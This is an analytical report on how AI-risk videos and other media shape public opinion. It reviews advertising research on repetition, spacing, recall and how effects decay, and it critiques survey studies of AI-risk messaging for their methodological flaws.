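A bored YouTube viewer can skip the next video and so avoid the exposure that would have annoyed them. The laboratory evidence of harm therefore applies better to unskippable advertisements than to a channel's own videos. For a channel, the more likely harm from repetition is that people stop watching. A short-video feed falls between the two, because users don't choose the next clip but can swipe it away. All these experiments predate TikTok, and their turning points don't apply to clips that many people abandon within a second.

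Exposure in ordinary life is also more spread out than in experiments, where attitudes peak at ten exposures. Tripling the amount of advertising in the Tips campaign still led more smokers to try to quit, even though those who saw the larger campaign saw an average of about 28 ads in three months.

### Spacing the exposures

Sahni (2011), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, measured the effect of the time between advertisements in 11 experiments on an Indian restaurant search website. The experiments randomised whether a visit could include a banner for a particular restaurant, and then whether each page displayed it. In most data on repetition, people who see more advertisements differ from those who see fewer, and randomisation avoided this problem.

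On visits that could include the banner, people were 15% more likely to open the restaurant's page and 48% more likely to look at its phone number. Earlier banners reduced the effect of later ones. Five banners on a second visit raised the estimated chance of opening the restaurant's page by 1.5% for someone who had seen none on the first visit, but by only 0.5% for someone who had seen five.

The timing of the visits mattered as well. Among people who saw more than two banners on their second visit, 2.5% opened the restaurant's page on their third visit if the first two were within a week of each other, compared with 4.4% if the gap was longer. This comparison is weaker than the randomised ones, because visitors chose when to return and frequent visitors may have different tastes. After adjusting for the number of banners and the time since the last visit, Sahni still found a benefit from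 spacing when the first two visits were up to 15 days apart.

The standard model of advertising cannot produce this result. It treats past advertising as a stock of goodwill that shrinks by a fixed proportion each period:

goodwill now = ρ × goodwill in the last period + new advertising

Here ρ is the share that carries over. Moving an advertisement further into the past always lowers the total, so the best schedule for any decision puts every advertisement just before it. Sahni's alternative comes from research on memory. An advertisement seen *a* days ago has a remaining strength of a^(−d), and the rate of decay d depends on how fresh the memory already was when the advertisement appeared:

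d = b + c × strength of the existing memory

An advertisement therefore fades faster if it arrives while the previous one is still fresh. The table shows the model's results for two advertisements ten days after the second one, using invented values of 0.3 for b and 0.5 for c.

| | One day apart | Seven days apart |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining strength of the first | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Remaining strength of the second | 0.16 | 0.26 |
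| Total | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The wider gap weakens the effect of the first advertisement but strengthens that of the second by more. With these values, the spaced pair has a larger effect only from about five days after the second advertisement. Bunching advertisements would therefore work better for a campaign aimed at a vote this week, and spreading them out would suit one aimed at a vote next month. Based on the data, Sahni rejected the goodwill model in favour of this one.

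*Planning Media Schedules in the Presence of Dynamic Advertising Quality* supports breaks for a different reason. In its model, an advertisement loses quality while it runs continuously and recovers while it is off the air, so a campaign that runs in bursts can create more total awareness than a continuous one.

For AI risk media, both results favour releasing related videos some time apart. The best interval is much less certain, because a restaurant banner only has to remind a hungry person that a restaurant exists, while a film about AI has to persuade people of something they may never have considered.

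### New looks and new arguments

People can tire of a single advertisement or of the theme behind a whole series. Bass, Bruce and colleagues (2007) point out in *Wearout Effects of Different Advertising Themes* that models of advertising usually assume a single message, while companies run several themes, each in several versions. For AI risk media, the *AI 2027* scenario is a theme, and one film about it is a version.

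Schumann, Petty and Clemons (1990), in *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation*, tested which kind of variety helps. They made up a brand of pen and showed students advertisements for it in a slide show. To make the pen relevant to some students, they told them that they would choose a free pen afterwards and that the brand would soon be on sale in their city. They told the other students that they would choose a different gift and that the pen would be sold only on the distant East Coast.

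In the first experiment, with 294 students, the advertisements differed in layout, wording and endorser but always made the same six arguments. Varying the advertisements improved ratings of the pen only among students with no stake in pens. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who saw four different versions rated the pen 2.10, while those who saw one version four times rated it 0.93. After eight exposures the ratings were 1.38 and 1.03, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

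The second experiment, with 200 students, kept the campaign's look constant and varied its arguments. This time, variety raised ratings among students who expected to choose a pen. After three exposures, those who saw new arguments each time rated the campaign 1.15, compared with −1.05 for those who saw the same ones. After five exposures, this benefit had also disappeared.

Schumann and colleagues suggest that heavy repetition may have worn out the theme, since every version in the first experiment used the same idea of endorsers from different careers. That is plausible, but the experiments did not compare one theme with several. Each group also had only about 20 to 30 students, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit at the higher dose.

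Uninterested students who saw the same pen advertisement four times liked the pen less than those who saw it once. This fits poorly with the rest of the literature, including Batra and Ray's results, which suggest that such people should tire slowly. Crowding 20 advertisements into one short session may have annoyed the students. Their recall still improved, from 1.50 out of 2 after four showings to 1.87 after eight.

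If the pattern holds for AI risk media, people new to the subject would benefit from seeing the same arguments presented in new ways. People who already follow it would need new arguments, and retelling the old ones with better animation would have little effect on them.

### The fifth video about the same scenario

Trazzi claims that understanding AI safety takes repeated exposure, but also that the same people follow every channel, so many videos about one idea add less than their combined views suggest. Both claims can hold if each exposure adds something different, as in his account of *AI 2027* in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*. The podcast interview gave him a first intuition, the full text added details and nuances, Spartz's video made him feel the scenario, and the board-game pieces in the 80,000 Hours film made it more concrete. Cutting clips from interviews later fixed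 the main points in his mind, though he still lacked much of the background research.

A simple model reproduces both claims. Suppose the scenario has ten points worth understanding, and each video teaches the viewer half of the points they don't yet understand.

| Video about the scenario | Points it adds | Points understood so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 1.3 | 8.8 |
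| Fourth | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Fifth | 0.3 | 9.7 |

One video teaches a new viewer only five of the ten points, so repetition is necessary. The fifth video adds almost nothing for someone who has seen the other four, but a newcomer who starts with it learns five points. If someone changes their mind only after grasping nine points, the fourth video gets them there, and the first three will seem to have failed.

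The model also supports Trazzi's view that *Writing Doom* would do more for such a viewer than the average *AI 2027* video. With ten new points of its own, the film would add 5, compared with an average of 1.9 for the five videos. The figure for the film is probably too high, because Trazzi describes it as a new way of framing older arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a devoted viewer will already know some of them.

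His proposed weight for originality attaches to the video, but the value of originality depends on who is watching. With the same numbers, suppose 80% of an audience has seen four videos about the scenario and the rest are newcomers. A fifth video adds an average of 1.25 points per viewer, and a wholly original film adds 5, four times as much. If only 20% have seen the other four, the fifth video adds 4.1 points, and the original film adds only about a fifth more than that.

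The 80,000 Hours film was a retelling, but with 8.9 million views it probably reached many newcomers, to whom its lack of originality hardly mattered. A funder should pay extra for originality mainly when much of a channel's audience also watches other AI risk videos.

### How to detect wear-out on a channel

Creators often notice a problem when views fall, but a fall in views does not necessarily mean that the message has stopped working on those who watch. YouTube may be recommending the video to fewer people, the title may be weak, or a rival film may have come out the same week. The channel may also have already reached most of the people likely to be interested.

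The second 80,000 Hours film drew far fewer views than the first, but the average view was about as long, so people who clicked evidently did not get bored sooner. Wear-out is still possible, because people tired of the subject may not have clicked.

Even a survey of viewers can mislead if it reports only an average. In this invented example, agreement with a video's main claim rises by the same amount in each group both times:

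| | Earlier video | Later video |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Returning viewers | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Gain among newcomers | 5 points | 5 points |
| Gain among returning viewers | 1 point | 1 point |
| Average gain per viewer | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |

Views fall by 60% and the average gain by more than a quarter, even though neither group has become less responsive. Conversely, a channel's views can hold steady while its regular viewers stop responding, if recommendations keep bringing in new ones.

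To find wear-out, a channel would have to measure the response to each new video separately for people who had seen none, one, two or more of its earlier videos. Participants could share their YouTube watch history, because people often misreport what they have watched. If 90% of regular viewers already agree that advanced AI is dangerous, their agreement can rise by at most 10 points, so a small gain may just mean that the earlier videos worked, not that viewers have tired of the message. Questions about specific arguments would show whether regular viewers are still learning anything. Asking people to list their thoughts, as Cacioppo and Petty did, could show whether they raise more objections as they watch more videos.

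The sample also has to include people who stopped watching. Anyone who gave up on a channel after the third video will be missing from a survey attached to the tenth, so the survey will understate wear-out. A better design follows everyone who saw an early video and randomly assigns them to watch a new video on the same theme, one on a different theme, or one unrelated to AI. The old theme has worn out if it still affects newcomers but no longer affects people who have seen several videos about it, while the new theme affects both groups.

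## What viewers remember and how fast effects fade

A study that follows viewers from one video to the next needs to find out what they have already seen and how long it affected them. Few people share their watch history, so researchers mostly ask them what they remember. Advertisers often also treat a well-remembered message as a successful one.

### Ways of asking

Singh, Rothschild and Churchill explain that people in a recall test have to describe the advertisement themselves. In a recognition test, they only have to identify it when they see it again, which is easier. The table shows how a survey might ask about an invented film called *Off Switch*.

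| Measure | Question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided recall | "What have you seen lately about dangers from AI?" | A sample of the public |
| Aided recall | "Have you seen a film called *Off Switch*?" | A sample of the public |
| Recognition | The interviewer plays a clip: "Have you seen this before?" | A sample of the public |
| Ad recall lift | "Do you remember seeing an ad for *Off Switch* in the past two days?" | People who were shown the ad, and similar people who were not |

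Researchers use these labels loosely. *The Validity of Impressions as a Media Dose Metric*, a study of an anti-smoking campaign in California, classed a question as unaided even though it named the state health department as the sponsor. Its "prompted ad recall" was a recognition test, because people watched each advertisement before answering. In *Adolescents' Aided Recall of Targeted and Non-Targeted Tobacco Communication Campaigns*, interviewers described the advertisements in words, including one in which a tiny man bullies a teenager. A funder comparing recall of two films should therefore check the wording of both surveys.

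The right measure of memory depends on what viewers need to use it for. *Recognition as a Measure of Learning from Television Commercials* suggests that measuring recognition may be enough when people have little interest in a product. Recognition could also be a reasonable measure for a clip meant to make AI risk sound familiar. If a campaign aims to get people to raise the subject with friends or a legislator, unaided recall is more relevant, because they will have to remember it without being shown the clip again.

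Google and Meta sell advertisers a measurement called ad recall lift. The platform withholds an ad from a random share of the people who would otherwise have seen it, then asks both those people and the people who were shown the ad whether they remember it. If 24% of those shown the ad say yes and 18% of those not shown it do, the lift is 6 points. Because the split is random, the lift is good evidence that showing people the ad made them remember it, but a striking title could produce the same lift even if nobody took in the argument.

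### Cramming and spreading

Recall of a campaign also depends on its schedule. In a 1959 experiment, Hubert Zielske mailed 13 advertisements for a food product to two random groups of women. One group received an advertisement every week for 13 weeks, and the other received one every four weeks for a year. After the last mailing, 63% of the weekly group could recall the advertising, compared with 48% of the other group. But the weekly group forgot quickly once the mailings stopped, so the slower schedule produced higher average recall over the whole year.

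In *Effective Frequency*, Naples (1979) quotes the advertising researcher Charles Ramond, who concluded from this work that people start to forget an advertisement immediately, so unless they act almost at once, it will have no effect until something reminds them of it. His conclusion goes further than Zielske's evidence, which covered what women could recall, not what they thought of the product or whether they bought it.

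Exposures can also be too far apart. Heflin and Haygood (1985), in *Effects of Scheduling on Retention of Advertising Messages*, placed ten exposures in two and a half hours of television, which people watched over one day, one week, three weeks or five weeks. Recall and recognition of the brands were highest on the one-week and three-week schedules.

### Checking recognition against airtime

The best test of whether recognition measures exposure comes from the US anti-drug campaign. In the campaign's first evaluation, published by the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), interviewers played people recent advertisements and also asked each person about one that had never aired. On average, 47% of young people recognised a real advertisement, while 11% claimed to have seen a fake one.

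Young people were also about right on how often they saw the advertisements. They reported seeing each one they recognised about 0.5 times a week, and the average advertisement had 50 gross rating points (GRPs) in each week it aired, or half an exposure per person.

Southwell, Barmada and colleagues (2002), in *Can we measure encoded exposure?*, compared recognition of each advertisement with how heavily it was aired, measured in gross rating points (GRPs). The correlation was 0.82 for young people and 0.53 for their parents (1 would be a perfect match). Because these correlations are across advertisements, they show that heavily aired advertisements were better recognised on average, but not that any one person's answer was accurate.

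General questions performed worse. Westat and the Annenberg School for Communication, which ran the first evaluation, also asked how often people saw anti-drug advertising of any kind. The answers initially seemed to match the campaign's ad purchases. But the evaluators later found that the answers hardly changed from 2000 to 2003, although the amount of advertising did, so the early match was probably a coincidence. Researchers who ask only whether people have "seen anything about AI risk lately" could likewise miss a large change in what people were shown.

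Online advertising allows a more direct check because software can record who received an ad. *Validating Self-Reported Ad Recall as a Measure of Exposure to Digital Advertising* compared 458 people aged 18 to 34 who had received "truth" anti-smoking ads while browsing with 506 similar people who had not. The first group was more likely to remember the ads. Each additional exposure raised the odds of reporting more frequent exposure by 8%, so doubling those odds took about nine additional exposures. Memory seems to be a usable measure of whether someone saw an ad but a weak measure of how often they saw it.

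### Correcting for false claims

A fake advertisement makes it possible to estimate how many people really remember the real one. If *p* is the share who do, and *f* is the share of everyone else who would claim to anyway, then:

share who say yes = p + (1 − p) × f

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (share who say yes − f) ÷ (1 − f)

For the anti-drug campaign, *f* is the 11% who claimed to have seen the fake:

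p = (0.47 − 0.11) ÷ (1 − 0.11) = 0.40

About 40% of young people therefore recognised the average advertisement, rather than 47%. The same correction matters far more for a film with a small audience. In the earlier example, false claims raised a film's measured reach from its true value of 2% to 6.9%, and the correction brings it back to 2%. But with 1,000 people answering each question, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the survey could not rule out an audience of zero. With 10,000 people answering each question, the margin would be about 0.7 points.

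The correction assumes that the fake is as believable as the real film and that the question is equally easy to answer for both. When surveys don't show people the advertisement, more of them falsely claim to have seen it. Slater and colleagues (2011), quoted by Drug Policy Facts, asked young people about the later anti-drug campaign Above the Influence and two invented campaigns. In one group, 73% said they had definitely seen the real campaign, but 14.6% and 20.2% said the same of the invented ones.

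False claims also came disproportionately from the same people. Of those who claimed to have seen one invented campaign, 67% claimed to have seen the other, compared with about 20% if they had been guessing independently. Including two fake campaigns can therefore help identify unreliable respondents, which the formula cannot do because it only corrects the total.

### Memory without persuasion, and persuasion without memory

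People can remember a message that did nothing to change their minds, as many teenagers did with the anti-drug campaign. *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021), a randomised experiment on television advertising, found the same pattern. It assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group ads about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people, and surveyed them while the ads were running, one day after they stopped or three days after. Voters recalled the ads and a fact from one of them, but three of the four ads barely affected their opinions, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day.

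Whether an opinion outlasts the memory of a message can depend on how the person formed it. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between memory-based and online processing ("online" here has nothing to do with the internet). In memory-based processing, people form an opinion when they need to give one, using whatever they can remember, so the opinion may disappear once they forget the message. In online processing, they update a running judgement as they hear each argument and store only the result. They may keep that judgement long after forgetting the arguments.

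Hill and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read the positions of fictional candidates and later evaluated the candidates. Their evaluations reflected all the positions they had read, including those they could no longer recall. But when another researcher spread the positions over several weeks, the newest one dominated people's evaluations. Online processing, in which people update their opinion as they receive each piece of information, therefore seems less common under realistic conditions. However, a recall test a month after a film could still miss some people the film persuaded.

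### Why people who remember look more persuaded

People who already care about a subject pay more attention to a film about it, so comparing those who remember the film with those who don't will usually overstate its effect. *Mass Media and Memory Traces*, an analysis of the anti-drug campaign, lists airtime, interest and conversations with others among the likely influences on recognition. In *Development and evaluation of a social marketing campaign to address methamphetamine use*, 39.6% of people who had used methamphetamine recalled a Los Angeles County campaign, compared with 20.8% of those who never had. The county aimed the campaign at high-risk groups, which may explain part of this gap.

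An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 1,000 people watch a film that changes nobody's mind. Before watching, 300 of them were worried about AI and 700 were not. A month later, 60% of the worried group and 30% of the others remember the film.

| | Remember the film | Don't remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 180 | 120 |
| Not worried | 210 | 490 |
| Share worried | 46% | 20% |

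The film appears to have raised worry by 26 points, although its true effect is zero. Adjusting for age, education and earlier opinions can reduce this error, but only for differences that researchers have measured. Even then, as Westat and the Annenberg School warned, the outcome (here, worry) could cause the recall.

Using GRPs instead of recall avoids the problem, because a person's interest in a subject does not determine how much advertising their city receives. However, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns* points out that GRPs give only an average for a whole area. A randomised trial can avoid both problems because researchers assign who sees the film.

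### The half-life formula

Advertising models often express decay as a half-life, the time it takes for an effect to fall by half:

effect after t days = initial effect × 0.5^(t ÷ half-life)

If a film raises support for AI regulation by 8 points and that effect has a half-life of 10 days, 4 points remain after 10 days, 2 after 20 and 1 after 30.

The goodwill model of advertising implies the same curve. If a share ρ of the goodwill carries over from one week to the next, the half-life in weeks is ln 0.5 ÷ ln ρ. When 80% carries over, the half-life is 3.1 weeks, and 11% of the original effect remains after ten weeks. The formula assumes that the same proportion disappears in every period, which is often wrong.

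### Election advertising

The best-known evidence of rapid decay comes from an experiment in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011). In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let the researchers randomise about $2 million of television and radio advertising. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the randomised-trials research centre J-PAL, they randomly chose when television advertising would start in 18 media markets and how much would run, while a daily survey asked voters whom they supported.

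According to a passage quoted by Washington Monthly (2012), each 1,000 gross rating points (GRPs) raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 points in the week the ads ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, or practically zero. The main ad showed Texas landscapes while Perry talked about his pride in the state. It gave voters little to think through, so its effect may have faded faster than that of a detailed argument.

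Hill and colleagues measured how the effect of campaign advertising faded day by day, using about 12,000 interviews from the last two months of the 2000 presidential campaign. They compared voters' preferences with the advertising in their local market over the previous six weeks. The effect had a half-life of about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was only one to two days, and they found no lasting effect. But they had much less data on early advertising in those races, so they could easily have missed one.

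These estimates are less secure than those from Texas because nobody randomised the advertising. But Hill and colleagues adjusted for local campaigning and each week's news, and they found no effect among people who watched no television news, as one would expect if the ads were responsible.

Hill and colleagues found that a small effect of the presidential ads lasted at least six weeks. About half of the total effect on Election Day came from ads in the final week and half from ads in the five weeks before it. A constant four-day half-life would leave 30% of an effect after one week, 9% after two weeks and less than 0.1% after six, so the decay must have slowed over time.

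That pattern would arise if most of an effect vanished quickly and a small part lasted. The table compares two curves for an invented film that initially shifts opinion by 10 points. In one, 8 points fade with a four-day half-life and 2 points are permanent. In the other, all 10 points fade with a single half-life, chosen so that the two curves match on day 4.

| Day | Mostly temporary, partly permanent | Simple half-life |
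|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 28 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart in the first week, but after four weeks one effect is seven times as large as the other. Measuring how much of an effect lasts therefore requires a follow-up later than the first few days, and measuring the shape of the decay requires more than one follow-up.

Short-lived effects can still matter if people act on them in time. Hill and colleagues found that the advertising also affected actual votes in 2000. Effects can last longer if viewers keep seeing similar messages, as they might if YouTube recommends them more videos about AI.

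### What remains after a month

In some experiments, the effects of written arguments have lasted longer than those of campaign ads. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two randomised experiments with five opinion articles. The articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effects persisted for at least a month. By contrast, Hill and colleagues cite an experiment on urban growth in which most of the effect of strong arguments had disappeared after 21 days, except among a small group of people who especially enjoyed thinking hard.

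In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk for about eight minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then contacted them again more than a month later. By the study's main method, which compares each person's later change with their immediate change, 34% of the effect on candidate preference remained. The estimate falls to 25% if we assume that the 16% of participants who didn't return had gone back to their original views.

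This method may show persistence where there is none, because people's answers to the same question vary slightly from one occasion to the next. Someone whose first answer was unusually low will tend to answer higher eight minutes later and again a month later, even if the chatbot had no effect. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first answer, but the second still adds information about the person's settled view. Their simulations supporting the method assume that the first answer is exact.

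Comparing the randomised groups directly avoids this problem. In that comparison, 26% of the initial effect on candidate preference remained, but this was not significantly different from zero. Persistence was also uneven for vote choice. The effect on the chance of voting for Harris was 3.06 points at first and 2.97 at follow-up, while the effect for Trump fell from 2.22 points to 0.04.

### How long AI risk messages might last

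Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, questioned people before and after they saw a video or article. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose by 6.8 points. The study did not measure how long the effects lasted, but its summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. After a month, the rise would be 3.4 points if half of it remained, 1.8 points if 26% remained (as in the chatbot study), and 0.04 points if it had a half-life of four days.

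The effects of AI risk films may last longer than those of election ads. By the last weeks of a campaign, people who think carefully about politics have mostly chosen a candidate, so those still open to persuasion tend to be less attentive. Many careful thinkers may not yet have formed an opinion on AI risk. People who choose to watch a long film are also likely to think harder about it than people who sit through an ad. Participants in a paid survey did not choose the film, so their results may understate how long it affects its usual audience.

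Knowledge may also last longer than opinions, as it did for the voters who remembered a fact from an interest-group ad. A follow-up should therefore measure both what people understood and what they believe, especially if the film is meant to introduce the subject.

A study that follows up with viewers weeks later would need many more people than one that stops when the film ends. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect a quarter of the original size takes about 16 times as many participants, plus enough to replace those who drop out. The follow-up also needs a comparison group, because news about AI could make viewers more worried even as the film's effect faded.

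## Changes in belief and attitude after AI risk media

A funder should ask how much of Georgiadis's 6.8-point rise the media caused before asking how long it lasted. Surveys on AI risk messages usually question the same people before and after exposure, or ask them whether they changed their minds, and few include a comparison group.

### A few minutes of video or text

Georgiadis ran ten online surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, each with 50 people from the United States or the Netherlands. Each group saw one item, such as a CNN video of almost six minutes or a 500-word explainer from Vox. According to the *Paper Summary* of the study, people's average estimate of the extinction risk rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed and ranked the events they thought could cause extinction. On average, 40% of each group ranked AI higher afterwards or added it to their list, and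 this share ranged from 26% to 64% across the items.

The Observatory published two more surveys in May 2023. One covered newer media items and changes in awareness, and the other covered how media exposure affected Americans' views of a moratorium on AI. All of this work is now mainly of historical interest, because ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time and people tested today would already have heard far more about AI.

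In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a 2025 pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts and spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is "highly tractable".

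The study is too weak to support that conclusion. Wilson never asked people for their opinion before they read the text, so they had to estimate how much their own views had changed. The answer scale offered three degrees of greater concern but only one of less concern, so someone answering at random would report greater concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned", so random answers would average 1.0. The readers averaged 1.5. Twenty of them were Wilson's friends and family, who may well have known what result Wilson hoped for.

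Wilson assigned the texts at random, so their effects can at least be compared with one another. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI scored highest for concern, at 1.88. A text about experts' warnings scored 1.52, although its readers finished in less than half the time. With only 25 readers per text, chance could easily explain the gap.

### Counting only the people who moved up

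Georgiadis's figure of 40% has a different flaw. It includes everyone who moved AI up the list but does not subtract those who moved it down. Georgiadis treated estimates of extinction risk similarly, classing a lower estimate as "no effect".

People often give different answers to the same question a few minutes apart, because they are unsure or careless. Suppose 40% of a film's viewers change their answer at random, half of them moving up and half moving down. The table compares this film, which has no effect, with one that persuades people.

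| | Film with no effect | Film with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer goes up | 20% | 35% |
| Answer stays the same | 60% | 60% |
| Answer goes down | 20% | 5% |
| "Converted", counting only rises | 20% | 35% |
| Rises minus falls | 0 points | 30 points |

A researcher who counts only rises would report that the useless film converted a fifth of its audience.

Random changes probably don't explain all of Georgiadis's 40%, since that would require 80% of participants to change their ranking by chance. But people who have just watched a video about AI will think of AI when someone asks them to list dangers, even if the video didn't change their beliefs.

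A commenter on the summary suggested subtracting the average estimate before the video from the average afterwards, which accounts for the size of both rises and falls. Someone replied that the full paper also did this. The 6.8-point rise is such a difference, so random changes in opposite directions should mostly cancel out.

### What a comparison group reveals

An average can still change for reasons unrelated to the message, as an experiment on another subject shows most clearly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it, and found little or no effect. They randomly assigned Americans to read one of five packets of articles, each seven to eight pages long, and analysed 815 responses.

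Four of the packets were neutral explainers about language models or recommendation systems. The fifth, which 97 people read, warned about AI using excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiment. Hou and colleagues looked only at how the fifth packet's readers changed, but the four neutral groups can serve as a comparison. The table shows average changes on five-point scales, with the neutral groups weighted by size.

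| Opinion | Warning packet | Neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

The first column of the last row is very misleading on its own because the questions changed, which explains the apparent drop in worry about losing control of AI after people read several pages of warnings about it. Before reading, participants rated mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among those who had read the warnings.

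The question about society was identical both times. Even on that question, a study without a comparison group would have estimated the effect at 0.40 points instead of 0.50, because the neutral articles made people slightly more positive.

Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 3% of the warning group but 19% of one neutral group, so the remaining readers in the two groups may not be comparable. The result also depends on the neutral text. Worry about losing control rose by about 0.2 points more among readers of the warnings than among people who read about language models, which is half the difference in the table.

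A comparison group helps little if the groups are too small. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Each read one randomly assigned text, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned, but the changes were not statistically significant and were similar for all four texts.

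Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews that a short text can't easily shift. Some of the experts' comments fit this view, such as complaints that one text naively extended a trend on a graph. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, several times larger than most persuasion experiments find. It could therefore have missed a meaningful effect.

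### Answers meant to please

Participants who read a warning and then answer questions about danger can usually guess what the researcher hopes to find, especially if they answered the same questions beforehand. This can bias their answers, which psychologists call a demand effect. If one person in five raises their estimate by 20 points to be helpful, the average rises by 4 points, more than half of the increase that Georgiadis found. Adding a comparison group that reads a neutral text doesn't solve the problem, because that text doesn't give its readers a similar hint about what the researcher hopes to find.

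One solution is to give the comparison group a message with the same apparent aim. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on American support for science funding, tested a tool that helps people write about how a distant policy could affect their own lives, in this case through a 14-month wait for a specialist. One comparison group read a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, which made the desired answer just as easy to guess. Another used the tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, to check whether the writing itself had an effect.

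A study of an AI risk film could compare its viewers with people who read a plain article making the same argument. The difference between the two groups would be largely free of demand effects. However, it would show only how much more persuasive the film is than the article, so a funder would also need a group that saw neither.

### An hour at Harvard

Much longer exposures have the same problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

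Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The increase was concentrated among those who knew least about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
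|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

Random changes can't easily explain the top row, since nine people moved up and nobody moved down. They could more easily explain the fall among experts in the bottom row, which comes from two people who each lowered their estimate by about 20 points, the usual distance between neighbouring ranges in the middle of the scale.

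One would expect this pattern if newcomers had more to learn, but there are other explanations. People with weak opinions may also be more willing to give the answer they think a speaker wants, although the anonymous survey should have reduced this pressure. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so someone who had just learned a great deal might have decided in hindsight that they had known little. This would put the most persuaded people in the newcomers' row.

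The audience was also far from typical. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk didn't convince them. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average increase drops from 6.4 points to 4.4.

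Self-selection is less of a problem if the aim is to learn how a film affects its usual viewers, because they also choose to watch it. It becomes a serious problem when a funder applies the result to an advertising campaign that reaches everybody.

### Comparing the hour with the few minutes

The Harvard audience shifted by 6.4 points in an hour, and Georgiadis's participants by 6.8 points in a few minutes. Taken at face value, the additional 55 minutes or so achieved nothing. It is fairer to compare Georgiadis's participants with the 15 Harvard attendees who knew little about the subject, who shifted by 12 points. If the short items took about five minutes, the event lasted 12 times as long and had 1.8 times the effect. In the formula value = viewers × minutes^a, that gives:

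a = ln 1.8 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.2

This is far below the 0.85 that Abramovitch's preferences imply, and also below the 0.5 from the Tips anti-smoking campaign. Returns may therefore diminish steeply as one person watches for longer.

The comparison is too rough to prove it. Georgiadis asked about extinction within a century, while Kestin and Soares set no deadline, included disempowerment and told people to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. The talk came with counterarguments, which may have reduced its effect. The starting points also differed, and a shift from 13.5% to 20.3% is arguably larger than one from 50.5% to 56.9%, because it raises the odds by 63% rather than 29%.

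Demand effects could also make returns seem to diminish faster than they do. Suppose that in both studies 4 points of the increase came from participants trying to please the researchers. The real effects would then be 2.8 points for the short items and 8 points for the Harvard newcomers, and *a* would double to about 0.4. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to watch 5, 20 or 60 minutes of the same material, or something unrelated.

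### Which messages people prefer

Some researchers have asked which AI messages work best, without measuring how much any of them changes opinions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

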